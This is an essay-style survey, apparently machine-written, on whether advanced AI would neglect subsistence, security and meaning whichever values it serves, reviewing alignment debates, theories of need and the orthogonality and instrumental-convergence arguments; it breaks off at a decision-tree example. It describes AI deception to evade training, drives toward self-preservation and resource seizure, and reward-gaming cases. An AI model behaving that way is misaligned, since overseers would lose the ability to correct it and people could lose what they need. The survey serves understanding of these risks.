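# Whether advanced AI would neglect basic human needs, whoever's values it serves

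## What the claim says and how it differs from asking whose values AI should serve

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Value alignment means aligning AI with the goals or values of some person or group. Much of the argument about the field concerns whether that group should be a company, a government, one culture or everyone alive. Some writers have a different worry, that advanced AI would leave people without the basic things they need, whichever group's values it served. If they are right, settling whose values to use would not protect anyone from that outcome.

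A fundamental need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever else that person wants. Philosophers disagree about which needs are fundamental, but the worry about AI usually concerns three kinds. Subsistence covers the food, water, air, warmth, shelter and health care that keep a person alive. Security is dependable protection of life, body and livelihood against violence, seizure and sudden loss. Meaning is having purposes, relationships and a role that a person finds worthwhile. A preference is whatever a person wants or would choose, and it can conflict with a need. For example, a heavy smoker may prefer cigarettes to almost anything but still needs working lungs.

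Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal, and in *Aligned with Whom?* Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the term to AI. The principal of an AI system is the person, firm or state whose instructions or values it serves. The claim is that people will go without things they need, and that replacing the principal would make no difference. Most of the difficulty is in the second part.

### The objection "aligned with whose values?"

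People disagree, so it is hard to see how an AI could serve humanity in general. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller illustrated the problem with small-scale examples in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). A household robot serving two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease cannot please all of them. An AI adviser to an army platoon serves a lieutenant, several sergeants and their soldiers, who differ in their careers and appetite for risk, on a battlefield that also holds enemy troops and a few thousand civilians. Miller doubted that any technique for learning preferences could handle such conflicts.

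Korinek and Balwit address part of the problem by distinguishing two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation, and does not change course. The model did what Mark asked, so it had direct alignment but not social alignment.

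Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks the question "whose values?" needs an answer. Gabriel distinguishes the technical task of getting values into a machine from the normative task of deciding which values ought to go in. Korinek and Balwit, citing Gabriel's work, list six things AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. These can lead to different actions, since an assistant that follows instructions will order someone a fifth bottle of whisky, but one that follows interests might not. In a 2025 article summarised in PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling consider the popular answers that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many different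 settings. Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes and meet a standard of public justification, according to the talk summary in University of Oxford's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025).

Some researchers have tried to build such processes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a method that draws a model's written principles from public deliberation. But the normative half of the field is still underdeveloped. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews the most cited alignment papers, and so few of them defined human values that the review had to include a separate question on whether they did so at all. Everyone doing this work assumes that the choice of values changes what the AI will do to people. The claim about needs contradicts that assumption, at least for food, safety and purpose.

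Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, wrote that humanity has no agreed conception of the good life for an AI to align with. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this objection rests on a misunderstanding. In a reply that Gardels printed in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell said that nobody he knew of in the field expected to put a single universal set of values into a machine. He uses "value" as economists do, to mean how desirable anything, even a pizza, is to someone. He wants machines to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer, and to remain unsure of their predictions. Decisions that affect people who want different things will involve trade-offs, as they do when the United Nations or a company makes them.

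Russell writes, "The survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma." He argues that a machine could settle most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe for humanity. This does seem to weaken the objection considerably. Religious conservatives and secular liberals fight over schooling and sex, and hardly ever over whether children should have clean water, though they may well disagree about who should pay for it. However, Russell's answer helps only if the machine has learned from human preferences.

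In *Aligned to whom?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the question of whose values AI should serve moot at present, because humanity cannot get any particular goals into an AI. They are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks, and they expect that rushing to build it would kill everybody, including its builders. They also think the question does harm, because it encourages governments to treat superintelligence as a prize worth racing for. Their own answer is coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would look for what all living people would agree on if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish they were, but they regard debating it now as a distraction. A commenter on Miller's post made a similar point, comparing the question to arguing over a rocket's destination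 when the rocket may explode on the launch pad. Miller replied that the destination matters a great deal if most people would enjoy seeing rockets rain fire on their enemies.

The premise that developers cannot instil the goals they choose in an AI is open to dispute. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, holds that developers can already train AIs to share the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a single-party state cadre or a devout religious traditionalist. This is partly compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Training a model to hold to a world view in conversation is good evidence that developers can shape behaviour, but Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for a way to aim a superintelligence precisely and robustly. That is a stricter standard, and nobody has been able to test whether it can be met because no superintelligence has existed.

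Even on these arguments' own premises, it may still matter whose values AI serves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, meaning that a very powerful system aimed at a slightly wrong goal would produce a worthless future. People's values also differ slightly from one another's. Carlsmith notes that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would seek universal bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, would seek nothingness. If such small differences are enough to make the future worthless, it matters enormously which human is in charge. Carlsmith doubts that things are so bleak, and thinks a great many humans would do far better than an AI that cared only about paperclips, in part because they wouldn't kill everyone. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander,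 who observes that moral systems mostly agree about everyday cases, such as whether to steal from the poor, and disagree about extreme ones. Feeding people is an everyday case, so there is some reason to expect that AI would meet basic needs despite differences in whose values it serves, even differences that would ruin more ambitious projects.

### Four readings of "whoever's values it serves"

The phrase covers at least four different stories, and evidence for one of them does little for the rest.

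On the indifference reading, the AI takes on nobody's values and gives human lives no weight when choosing what to do. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied the two ideas behind this reading. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake), so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because these help achieve almost any goal.

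Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would have no hostility toward people, but in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, which include human bodies and farmland. Showing that such a machine would kill people takes further argument, because orthogonality by itself is a thesis about which minds are possible. Bostrom accepts that designers might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks the pi machine would probably be easier to build.

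The selection reading starts from the opposite assumption, that engineers succeed and the AI begins with good values. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary by Will Petillo, sets out this argument, called substrate-needs convergence, in nine steps. A self-sustaining system has to repair, replace and copy its own parts, and it cannot foresee every effect of doing so. Some parts will come to promote their own growth, and these will spread, much as a cancer cell does once it escapes the immune system. Suppose the system runs the world's chip factories. Making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to humans, so subsystems that expand production would tend to displace subsystems that limit it to keep a nearby town's air clean. According to the argument, the Earth eventually becomes uninhabitable for living things, whatever values the engineers put in. Petillo takes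 no position on whether the argument is true, but presents it as plausible enough to deserve a proper test.

A third possibility is that every AI obeys the person or organization it works for, but institutions stop supporting people because they no longer depend on them. Governments now rely on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers a state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits. Each company's AI does what the company asks, and the treasury's AI does what the treasury asks, but the state has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a say. By the same logic, it loses little if their clinics and schools decay. The paper concludes that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not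 sufficient. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this world would have direct alignment everywhere but very little social alignment.

The wants reading concerns an AI that gives people what they prefer but leaves a need unmet. Kulveit and colleagues remark that most people lack easy access to limitless affection, patience and understanding, which AIs can readily supply. A lonely man, for example, might find his AI companion less effort than his friends. The system satisfies his preference every evening, without ever disobeying or deceiving him, and after some years he has no friends left. *Positive Alignment* (2026) states the principle behind this worry, which is that preferences are useful data about what people value but should not themselves be the target of alignment. Russell's proposal is somewhat less vulnerable to this worry than it might seem, because he wants machines to predict which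 whole life a person would prefer, and the man might not have chosen this one if he had seen it in advance.

These cases differ in who loses and what they lose. The pi machine and the runaway factories would leave everyone, including the AI's owners, without the means to survive. A state that has no use for workers mainly endangers people who own nothing. The man with the companion is fed and safe but may have lost meaning in his life.

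### The basic objection

If an AI served someone well, and that person cared whether other people eat, it would make sure those people ate. Anyone who argues that AI would neglect human needs whoever's values it served has to explain what goes wrong in this case.

The indifference reading does not explain why an AI that serves someone's values would neglect basic needs, because it covers only AI that serves no one's. The pi machine neglects people because it was never given anyone's values. That is a failure of alignment, and a working method of alignment would fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares could grant all of this without changing their advice. If no one can aim a superintelligence, a kind builder would get the same catastrophe as a cruel one. Neglect would then depend entirely on the AI's values and not on the builder's.

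A fairly simple test for the other readings is to replace the principal with somebody who wants everyone to be fed, safe and usefully occupied, and keep the rest of the story the same. If the neglect stops, it depended on whose values the AI served. An obedient AI that starves a province on a dictator's orders would stop under the new principal, so that case fails the test and belongs to the familiar debate about whose values AI should serve.

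Proponents of the selection argument say it applies whoever's values an AI starts with, because the drift wears away kind and cruel values alike. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* responded by comparing the AI to a villager who loves his neighbours and learns that he will become a werewolf at the next full moon. The villager would kill himself first, and a superintelligence that cared about people and foresaw its own drift would presumably shut itself down. Another commenter objected that this assumes the AI would keep caring long enough to act. An AI that found lasting alignment impossible might instead turn to whatever other goals it had.

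The obedient economy is harder to judge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the story rely on either misaligned AI or power becoming concentrated in a few people. Its author guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. If a few people do end up with the power, everyone else's fate depends on how generous they are, so it again matters whose values AI serves.

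Whether an aligned AI could neglect basic needs depends largely on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what its developer wants, competition between many such AIs could still produce a result that no developer wanted. If an aligned AI carries out what humanity would want on reflection, the definition already rules out most neglect, so the objection is true mostly by definition and not much use. The case of the man and his companion raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The system was aligned with his preferences but, if he needed his friends, misaligned with his interests. Choosing between preferences and interests is part of Gabriel's normative question, so on the wants reading the debates about needs and values cannot be fully separated.

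## Deciding what counts as a fundamental need

The man with the AI companion has suffered neglect only if he needed his friends. If he only enjoyed their company, he has replaced one pleasure with another. Asking him won't settle which is true, because he may be content even if he needed them. Judging the claim about AI therefore requires a way to tell needs from preferences that doesn't depend entirely on what people say they want, and a reason to think the difference matters.

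### The form "A needs X in order to Y"

People use the word "need" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* includes the examples of a Ferrari that needs new leather seats and terrorists who need bomb-making equipment. Both claims could be true without giving anyone a reason to help.

Philosophers often write claims about needs in the form "A needs X in order to Y". For example, Mary needs a hat in order to avoid sunburn, and an arsonist needs a match in order to start a fire. Instrumentalists hold that every need serves some purpose Y, even when the speaker leaves it out. The political theorist Brian Barry concluded in 1965 that needs have no importance of their own and that the only interesting questions concern the ends they serve. If Barry is right, nobody can put needs ahead of values, because somebody must first decide that Y is worth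 having. That brings back the question of whose values AI should serve.

David Wiggins replied that "need" also has a categorical sense, in which the meaning of the word already fixes the purpose. For example, a parent who says the baby needs its nappy changed doesn't have to explain what for. A person needs something in this sense if they can't avoid harm without it.

McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, defends absolute needs, meaning needs that don't depend on anyone's purposes, without relying on how people use the word "need". A plant needs water even if nobody has any use for the plant, and it has no purposes of its own. If "purpose" means something in a mind, then instrumentalists, who hold that all needs depend on purposes, have to say that plants have no needs of their own, which is hard to believe. If they widen "purpose" to include biological functions, their opponents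 can agree that everything needed is needed for something, and the argument for instrumentalism fails. McLeod adds that humans must have certain biological needs met before they can form any conscious purposes.

This is a good argument that absolute needs exist, but it doesn't show that anyone should care about them. McLeod also treats these as separate questions. A weed needs water as much as a rose does, but the gardener has no reason to water it. Similarly, an AI could identify exactly what every human needs and do nothing about it.

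The dispute does have one practical consequence. The instrumentalist Per-Erik Liss held that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food, because he has no goal that food would serve. Absolutists answer that he still needs food even if he chooses not to eat. Their answer better fits the idea of a fundamental need, which a person has whatever else he wants. On their view, an AI that talked someone out of eating could still have deprived him of something he needed, even though he no longer wanted it.

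### Which needs matter morally

In *Necessity and desire* (1984), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked why people take a claim of need more seriously than a claim of desire. He thought a need has special moral force only if the person cannot escape the harm of going without by wanting something else. Someone who needs money for a holiday home could give up the idea. A sick person who needs medicine cannot escape the harm this way, and neither can an addict, who cannot get rid of the craving. McLeod counts Frankfurt as an instrumentalist, so a person can accept the "in order to" form and still rank some needs above ordinary desires.

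Counting addictions as fundamental needs is awkward when judging AI, because a company could make its product addictive and then take credit for meeting the need it created. It seems better to say that the addict needs to avoid the harms of withdrawal, and a treatment programme may meet that need better than another dose.

Frankfurt also warned against ranking every need above every desire. It often makes sense for people to give up something they badly need for something they only want, such as when a novelist loses sleep for weeks to finish a book. An AI that never allowed this would make many people miserable, even while protecting their needs.

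Wiggins offers a more detailed test. A need is vital if going without would be very bad, the person could not adapt to its absence, and hardly anything else could take its place. Drinking water easily meets all three conditions. Paid work is harder to classify, because a person without a job might get an income from the state and a sense of purpose from raising children or running a choir.

David Braybrooke instead tied needs to social roles. He counted something as a basic need if a person could not function as a citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. His list includes food, rest, companionship, education, recreation and freedom from harassment, including from being continually frightened. But the list depends on which roles a society has. If machines took over all the work, anything people needed only as workers would no longer count as a basic need.

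Len Doyal and Ian Gough's *A Theory of Human Need* (1991) depends less on particular roles. They define serious harm as fundamental disablement in pursuing one's vision of the good, and Gough, in *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, adds "whatever that vision is". A nun, a stockbroker and a revolutionary want very different lives, but none can pursue theirs while starving or severely psychotic. Doyal and Gough conclude that the two basic needs are physical health and autonomy, by which they mean the ability to form aims and act on them. Autonomy requires a sound enough mind, enough understanding of one's culture and some opportunity to do things that matter in it.

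Health and autonomy are too abstract to measure directly, so Doyal and Gough add a longer list of intermediate needs. It includes clean water, nutritious food, protective housing, health care, safe birth control, security in childhood, close relationships, education, and physical and economic security. In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough compares their theory with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. The two lists have a great deal in common, even though Doyal and Gough had not known about Nussbaum's when they finished their book. The motivation researchers Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, both psychologists, arrived at a similar list of three needs, which are competence, autonomy and relatedness. This agreement is some evidence that the lists describe people in general, though scholars at Western universities drew up all three.

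The philosopher David Miller sets a higher standard. He thinks people are harmed when they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society, so food is a need everywhere, but literacy is a need only where people must read to get by. If he is right, the threshold will move as AI spreads. If banks and hospitals stopped dealing with anyone who has no AI assistant, an assistant would become a need in Miller's sense.

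### Needs, satisfiers and Maslow's ordering

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef distinguished needs from satisfiers, the things and activities that meet them. He listed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He thought that these stay much the same across cultures while satisfiers vary enormously. Bread and rice, for example, both satisfy the need for subsistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of recreation, which some people find in music and others only in mountain walking. Max-Neef's distinction is the usual reply to the objection that needs are just whatever a culture has taught people to expect, which a critic could infer because a Bedouin may insist on camels and a young New Yorker on good internet access.

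Max-Neef also described pseudo-satisfiers, which are satisfiers that give a false sense of having met a need. An AI companion might be a pseudo-satisfier of affection, or it might really meet that need for some users. Only evidence about how users fare over time could show which.

The best-known list of needs is Abraham Maslow's, from 1943. Maslow put bodily needs at the bottom, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem and self-actualisation, and argued that people turn to each level once they have more or less satisfied the one below. If this were right, a society could put off worrying about meaning until everyone had food and safety. But Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and found little consistent support for this ordering. In a 2011 analysis of surveys from 123 countries, Louis Tay and Ed Diener found that people did tend to secure food and safety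 first, but that friends and respect contributed to their well-being largely independently of whether those needs were met.

### Objections to using needs at all

Braybrooke's *Meeting Needs* (1987) responds to economists who thought the concept of preference was more useful than the concept of need for every purpose. Preferences are easier to observe, because people reveal them whenever they buy something, but they also adapt to circumstances. People who have never had much may stop wanting more, and a system that measured only preferences would count their resignation as success. Gough's *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* adds that needs, unlike wants, have a point at which a person has enough, and that more of what meets one need can't make up for a lack of what meets another, as extra water can't make up for having nobody to talk to.

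Health care is an exception to the first of these points. Medicine keeps producing new treatments that prolong life, and no budget could pay for all of them for everyone. Critics of needs call this the "bottomless pit". If every untreated illness counted as neglect, every government in history would be guilty of it, so the threshold for health care has to depend on what a society could reasonably provide.

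Guy Fletcher makes a more fundamental objection in *Needing and Necessity*. He compares "needs" with "must", and argues that both words describe what has to be true for some standard to be met. In "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination", the standard is the election rules. In "Hillary needs water", the standard can't be morality, because if she were unconscious and severely dehydrated, with nobody close enough to help, no one would have a duty to give her water, but she would still need it. Fletcher suggests that the standard is her own well-being, and that the sentence means she cannot avoid harm without water. If so, talk about needs adds nothing to talk about harm. Fletcher concludes, "We don't need needs-talk", disagreeing with Wiggins, who called a 2005 paper on the subject *An Idea we Cannot do Without*.

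Fletcher's conclusion barely weakens the claim about AI, which can be restated as a prediction that people will suffer serious harm whichever principal the AI serves. His discussion of thresholds is more troubling. Felipe has a flourishing life until he catches an illness that would leave him alive and able to make decisions, but often in moderate pain and with much less enjoyment. He surely needs the transplant that would cure him, although he would stay above any bare minimum without it. Counting every loss of well-being as a harm would raise the threshold enough to include Felipe, but it would also include someone who wants a painkiller for a headache.

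No threshold fully avoids this problem. It matters very little for the more extreme predictions about AI, since people whose farmland has turned into computing hardware would fall below any threshold anyone has proposed. It matters a lot for predictions about meaning, because whether a comfortable but rather aimless population counts as deprived could depend almost entirely on where the judge sets the threshold.

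Other critics find lists of needs paternalistic. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. The equipment meets a need because it serves their health, while the library serves only an informed desire, yet it would be odd to make them take the equipment. Kenneth Minogue feared that obligations to meet needs would give governments an excuse to expand without limit. An AI with the power to meet needs over people's objections would be much more intrusive than the welfare states Minogue had in mind.

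Defenders reply that people can list needs without imposing them on anyone. Doyal and Gough propose that experts and the people affected decide together which satisfiers to provide. Often it is enough to make sure that people can meet a need and let them choose whether to do so. Amartya Sen's capability approach, which largely replaced basic needs in development policy, makes this central by measuring what people are able to do and be. Leaving the choice to people has sensible limits, though. For example, few people would argue that engineers who bring clean water to a village should keep the polluted well open to give the villagers a choice.

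For AI, a reasonable rule is that someone who turns down a real opportunity to meet a need is usually not a victim of neglect, unless the system that offered the opportunity also manipulated the choice. Under this rule, the man with the companion is a borderline case. He can still call his friends, but whether he could realistically go back to them after several years depends on facts about him, which no definition can settle.

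### Whether every value system protects needs

If every value system protected basic needs, an AI that faithfully served any of them would too. Hou and Green (2023) argue for something close to this in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*. They propose five values that AI should respect: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. People have to survive, and because they age and die, they also have to raise children and look after the environment. They can't do this alone, so they need society, and each generation has to teach the next. To do all of this, people need to know enough true things about the world.

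Hou and Green defend the list by *reductio ad absurdum*. If humanity adopted the opposite of any one of these values, they argue, it would die out, and no humans would be left to value anything. They conclude that valuing extinction is absurd, because it amounts to valuing the end of valuing. They draw support from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that because Kant's ethics assumes that human beings exist, the duty to keep humanity in existence must come first. They also sort the United Nations' development goals under the five headings, with hunger and clean water under survival.

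The argument shows that a society which rejected these values would not last, but not that nobody could coherently reject them. People can care about a world that won't contain them, as they do when they make wills. The argument also assumes that only humans can value things, which someone who welcomed AI successors would deny.

Hou and Green say that their five values apply to groups, and that not everyone has to live by all of them. People can die in a war to protect others, for instance. But this means an AI could honour all five values at the level of the species and still leave most people's needs unmet. A regime that fed and educated a tenth of its population and let the rest go hungry might keep humanity going for centuries.

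Ascetics are the traditional counterexample. Hermits give up property and company, and some Jains near the end of life vow to eat gradually less until they die. Both sincerely rank other things above their own needs. But these sacrifices are voluntary, and Jainism is famous for its strictness about harming others, so ascetics are poor evidence that anyone's values would have an AI withhold food from people who want it.

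People who would welcome AI successors are a better counterexample. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in an online magazine, quotes several of them. Asked about AI causing human extinction, the computer scientist Rich Sutton answered that it would be OK if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humanity should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about another 10% are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. These are one researcher's estimates and could easily be wrong, but Sutton's answer is enough to show that not every value system protects human survival in all circumstances.

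The essay argues mainly against total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the sum of well-being, minus suffering, across all sentient beings. If AIs became sentient, their well-being would count as much as anyone's, and they might produce far more of it from the same resources. Suppose a unit of electricity gives a person one unit of well-being and an AI a thousand. Moving the electricity from the person to the AI gains 999 units, and as long as those figures hold, under the theory people should move the last unit too. Philosophers have long called such a recipient a utility monster, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom renamed it a super-beneficiary.

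A utilitarian AI would give human lives their full weight in the calculation, and people would lose because the AIs' interests outweighed theirs. This differs from indifference, and also from a failure of alignment, since the system would be doing what its principal's values required.

Utilitarians could point to a compromise described by Shulman and Bostrom, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%, which may be plenty if the total is very large. The essay argues that nobody can steer the future so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. But the essay also accepts that there is no conclusive evidence that AIs feel anything, and utilitarians could respond that uncertainty about both sentience and ethics is a strong reason not to do anything irreversible to humanity.

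They could also object to the evidence. By the essay's own account, possibly none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction. Much of its case for utilitarian influence on AI companies consists of friendships, marriages and careers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These ties show that people know each other, but many people in the movement are not total utilitarians. The counterexample works as philosophy but is much weaker as a forecast of what AI companies will do.

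Even if the forecast were right, this kind of neglect would depend on whose values the AI served. The essay's own remedy is a change of values to Eigenism, a theory on which each person weighs others' well-being by how closely connected they are to that person.

Weighting by connection also has a drawback, because most people already care far more about their own and their family's needs than about strangers' needs. Ralph Waldo Emerson, urged to help the poor, asked, "Are they my poor?" Many philosophers and governments act on a milder version of this attitude. On one common view, strangers owe each other help only when life or serious bodily harm is at stake, and states owe expensive medical care to their own citizens but only famine or epidemic relief to foreigners. Kimberley Brownlee disagrees and argues for a general duty to keep company with people who have nobody else. That duty is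 demanding, and an AI that served an ordinary person's values would probably not act on it. Strangers could therefore expect only limited help with hunger, and even less with loneliness.

Doyal and Gough argue that a society that imposes duties on its members must ensure that they can fulfil those duties, and so owes them health and autonomy. This gives a reason to help strangers that doesn't rely on sympathy. The argument works well for a society that needs workers and soldiers. If AI did all the work and fighting, a state might ask very little of its citizens beyond obeying the law, and on this argument it would then owe them less.

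Value systems that protect basic needs can still differ on how to share supplies when they run short. Suppose one person is 1,000 kilocalories a day short of an adequate diet, another is 500 short, and there are only 600 to share. Dividing the food in proportion to need gives them 400 and 200, leaving them 600 and 300 short. Equalising the shortfall gives them 550 and 50, leaving each 450 short. A third rule, minimising total unmet need, would favour whoever's body makes better use of the food. All three rules would give the same result if there were enough food for both. When there isn't, an AI would need one of these rules or another, and the hungrier person has good reason to care whose values determine which.

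### Thresholds for subsistence, security and meaning

Security is easy to misjudge because it depends on what might happen as well as what does. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, analyses need in terms of how the quality of someone's life, or its expected quality, depends on having a thing. On this account, a family living below a cracked dam needs protection even if the dam holds. People also need protection if a powerful AI feeds them every day but could stop tomorrow without breaking any rule. They have subsistence without security, which can't be seen from a survey of their diets.

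Meaning is harder to observe, and the best available signs come from mental health. Gough reports that people with severe depression in widely different cultures share symptoms such as hopelessness, indecisiveness, a sense of futility and lack of energy, even where they explain the illness in incompatible ways. A lasting rise in these symptoms among people whose roles had disappeared, compared with similar people who had kept theirs, would be much better evidence about AI than a single case, which proves nothing because depression has many causes.

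| Need | Threshold | Observable sign of failure | Looks like neglect but is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Enough food, water, clean air, warmth, shelter and reasonably available health care to avoid death or lasting bodily damage | Wasting, stunted growth in children, or deaths that ordinary food, shelter or medicine would have prevented | An adult fasts for religious reasons, with food within reach and without pressure from anyone |
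| Security | Protection that people can rely on, so that a foreseeable attack, seizure or loss would not leave them injured, destitute or constantly afraid | People lose homes, income or physical safety without redress, or keep them only at the pleasure of someone who could withdraw them at will | A storm destroys a house, and insurance rehouses the family within days |
| Meaning | At least some purposes, relationships and a role that the person finds worthwhile, with a real chance to pursue them | Persistent hopelessness, futility and withdrawal, spreading through a group that has lost its roles or relationships | A retired widow lives alone and does no paid work, but is absorbed in her garden and sees as much of her friends as she wants |

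## Testing the argument that an indifferent AI would destroy the conditions of life

The most extreme prediction about AI is that an AI with nothing against people would still leave everyone without the food, air or warmth they need to stay alive. On this indifference reading, the AI gives human lives no weight. The full argument has five premises.

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
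2. Meeting human needs is a narrow target, and the goal it ended up with would probably miss.
3. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gather as much matter and energy as it could.
4. People depend on the same matter and energy, and survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions.
5. The AI would be able to take what it wanted.

If all five are true, people die as a side effect of some other project, much as field mice die when a farmer ploughs.

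### Whether a superintelligence could have any goal

The argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a machine could be highly intelligent whatever it was trying to achieve. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pains normally, except that he never minds a pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

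The example helps answer a common objection, that any mind clever enough to take over the world would also work out that killing people is wrong. Bostrom can accept that there are moral facts, and even that anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them. A machine might be unable to fully understand them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

However, the thesis only concerns which minds are possible. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow mentions the fair worry that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires it could have had, though he sets this aside for the sake of argument. The premise is very probably true, but it gives the conclusion little support by itself. Much more depends on which goals developers' methods would produce.

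### Whether its goal would leave people out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an indifferent AI would destroy the conditions of life. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems. An AI would therefore keep people flourishing only if it cared about exactly that. Caring a little might not be enough, because many ways of caring would not have that result. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous.

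Some of the outcomes that proponents of this argument fear are much worse for basic needs than others. One is an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. They count this as a catastrophe, but everyone in it might be fed and safe. Subsistence is easier to achieve than a wonderful future, since an AI could get a great deal wrong about what makes life worthwhile and still leave people with farmland and clean air. But it would have to aim for subsistence to some extent, because most projects have no use for farmland.

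The evidence that training produces unintended goals comes largely from small systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews two kinds of failure. In the first, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low learned to put a bucket over its head. In the second, the reward is right but the system learns a goal that fits only the situations it trained in. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. As an example of where this could lead, Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive several tumours so that it can test its drugs.

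Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks none of the real cases comes close to the disregard for human life in Russell's story. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes a similar complaint about a collection of examples by Shah and colleagues. In one, a language model meant to evaluate algebraic expressions had learned to ask the user at least one question first, even when it already had all the numbers. Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to show the failure, so the collection is poor evidence of how often it happens.

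Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the idea that an AI with values close but not identical to human values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky's examples remove one whole part of human values, such as boredom. Grace compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Image generators hardly ever leave out the nose, and the smaller errors they make still leave a recognizable face. Grace thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

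Grace allows an important exception. A system might understand its situation and pretend to have the goals its trainers want, so that they release it and it can pursue its own. Those goals could be almost anything, however good the training data. *If Anyone Builds It* may disagree with Grace mainly about how likely this is, and arguments about faces can't settle that question.

### Why most goals might favour gathering resources

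Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom later listed five convergent means: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine programmed to calculate pi will calculate more digits if nobody switches it off or changes its goal.

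Acquiring resources is the item that most threatens subsistence. Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal might not stop once it had enough. His example is a machine that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine keeps going if the extra resources take no effort to acquire and it has nothing better to do. Acquiring resources should also get easier as technology improves. One probe that builds copies of itself could in time colonise much of the universe after a single launch. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as a machine whose rivals have already claimed everything within reach.

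These stories are plausible, but Bostrom chose the machines in them to make his point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a claim about most goals.

A small decision tree shows how their argument works. Suppose an AI can either shut down, in which case it stays off for ever, or stay on and then settle permanently into one of three activities. The tree has four endings:

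- Shut down: off
- Stay on: calculate pi, make paperclips, or water a garden

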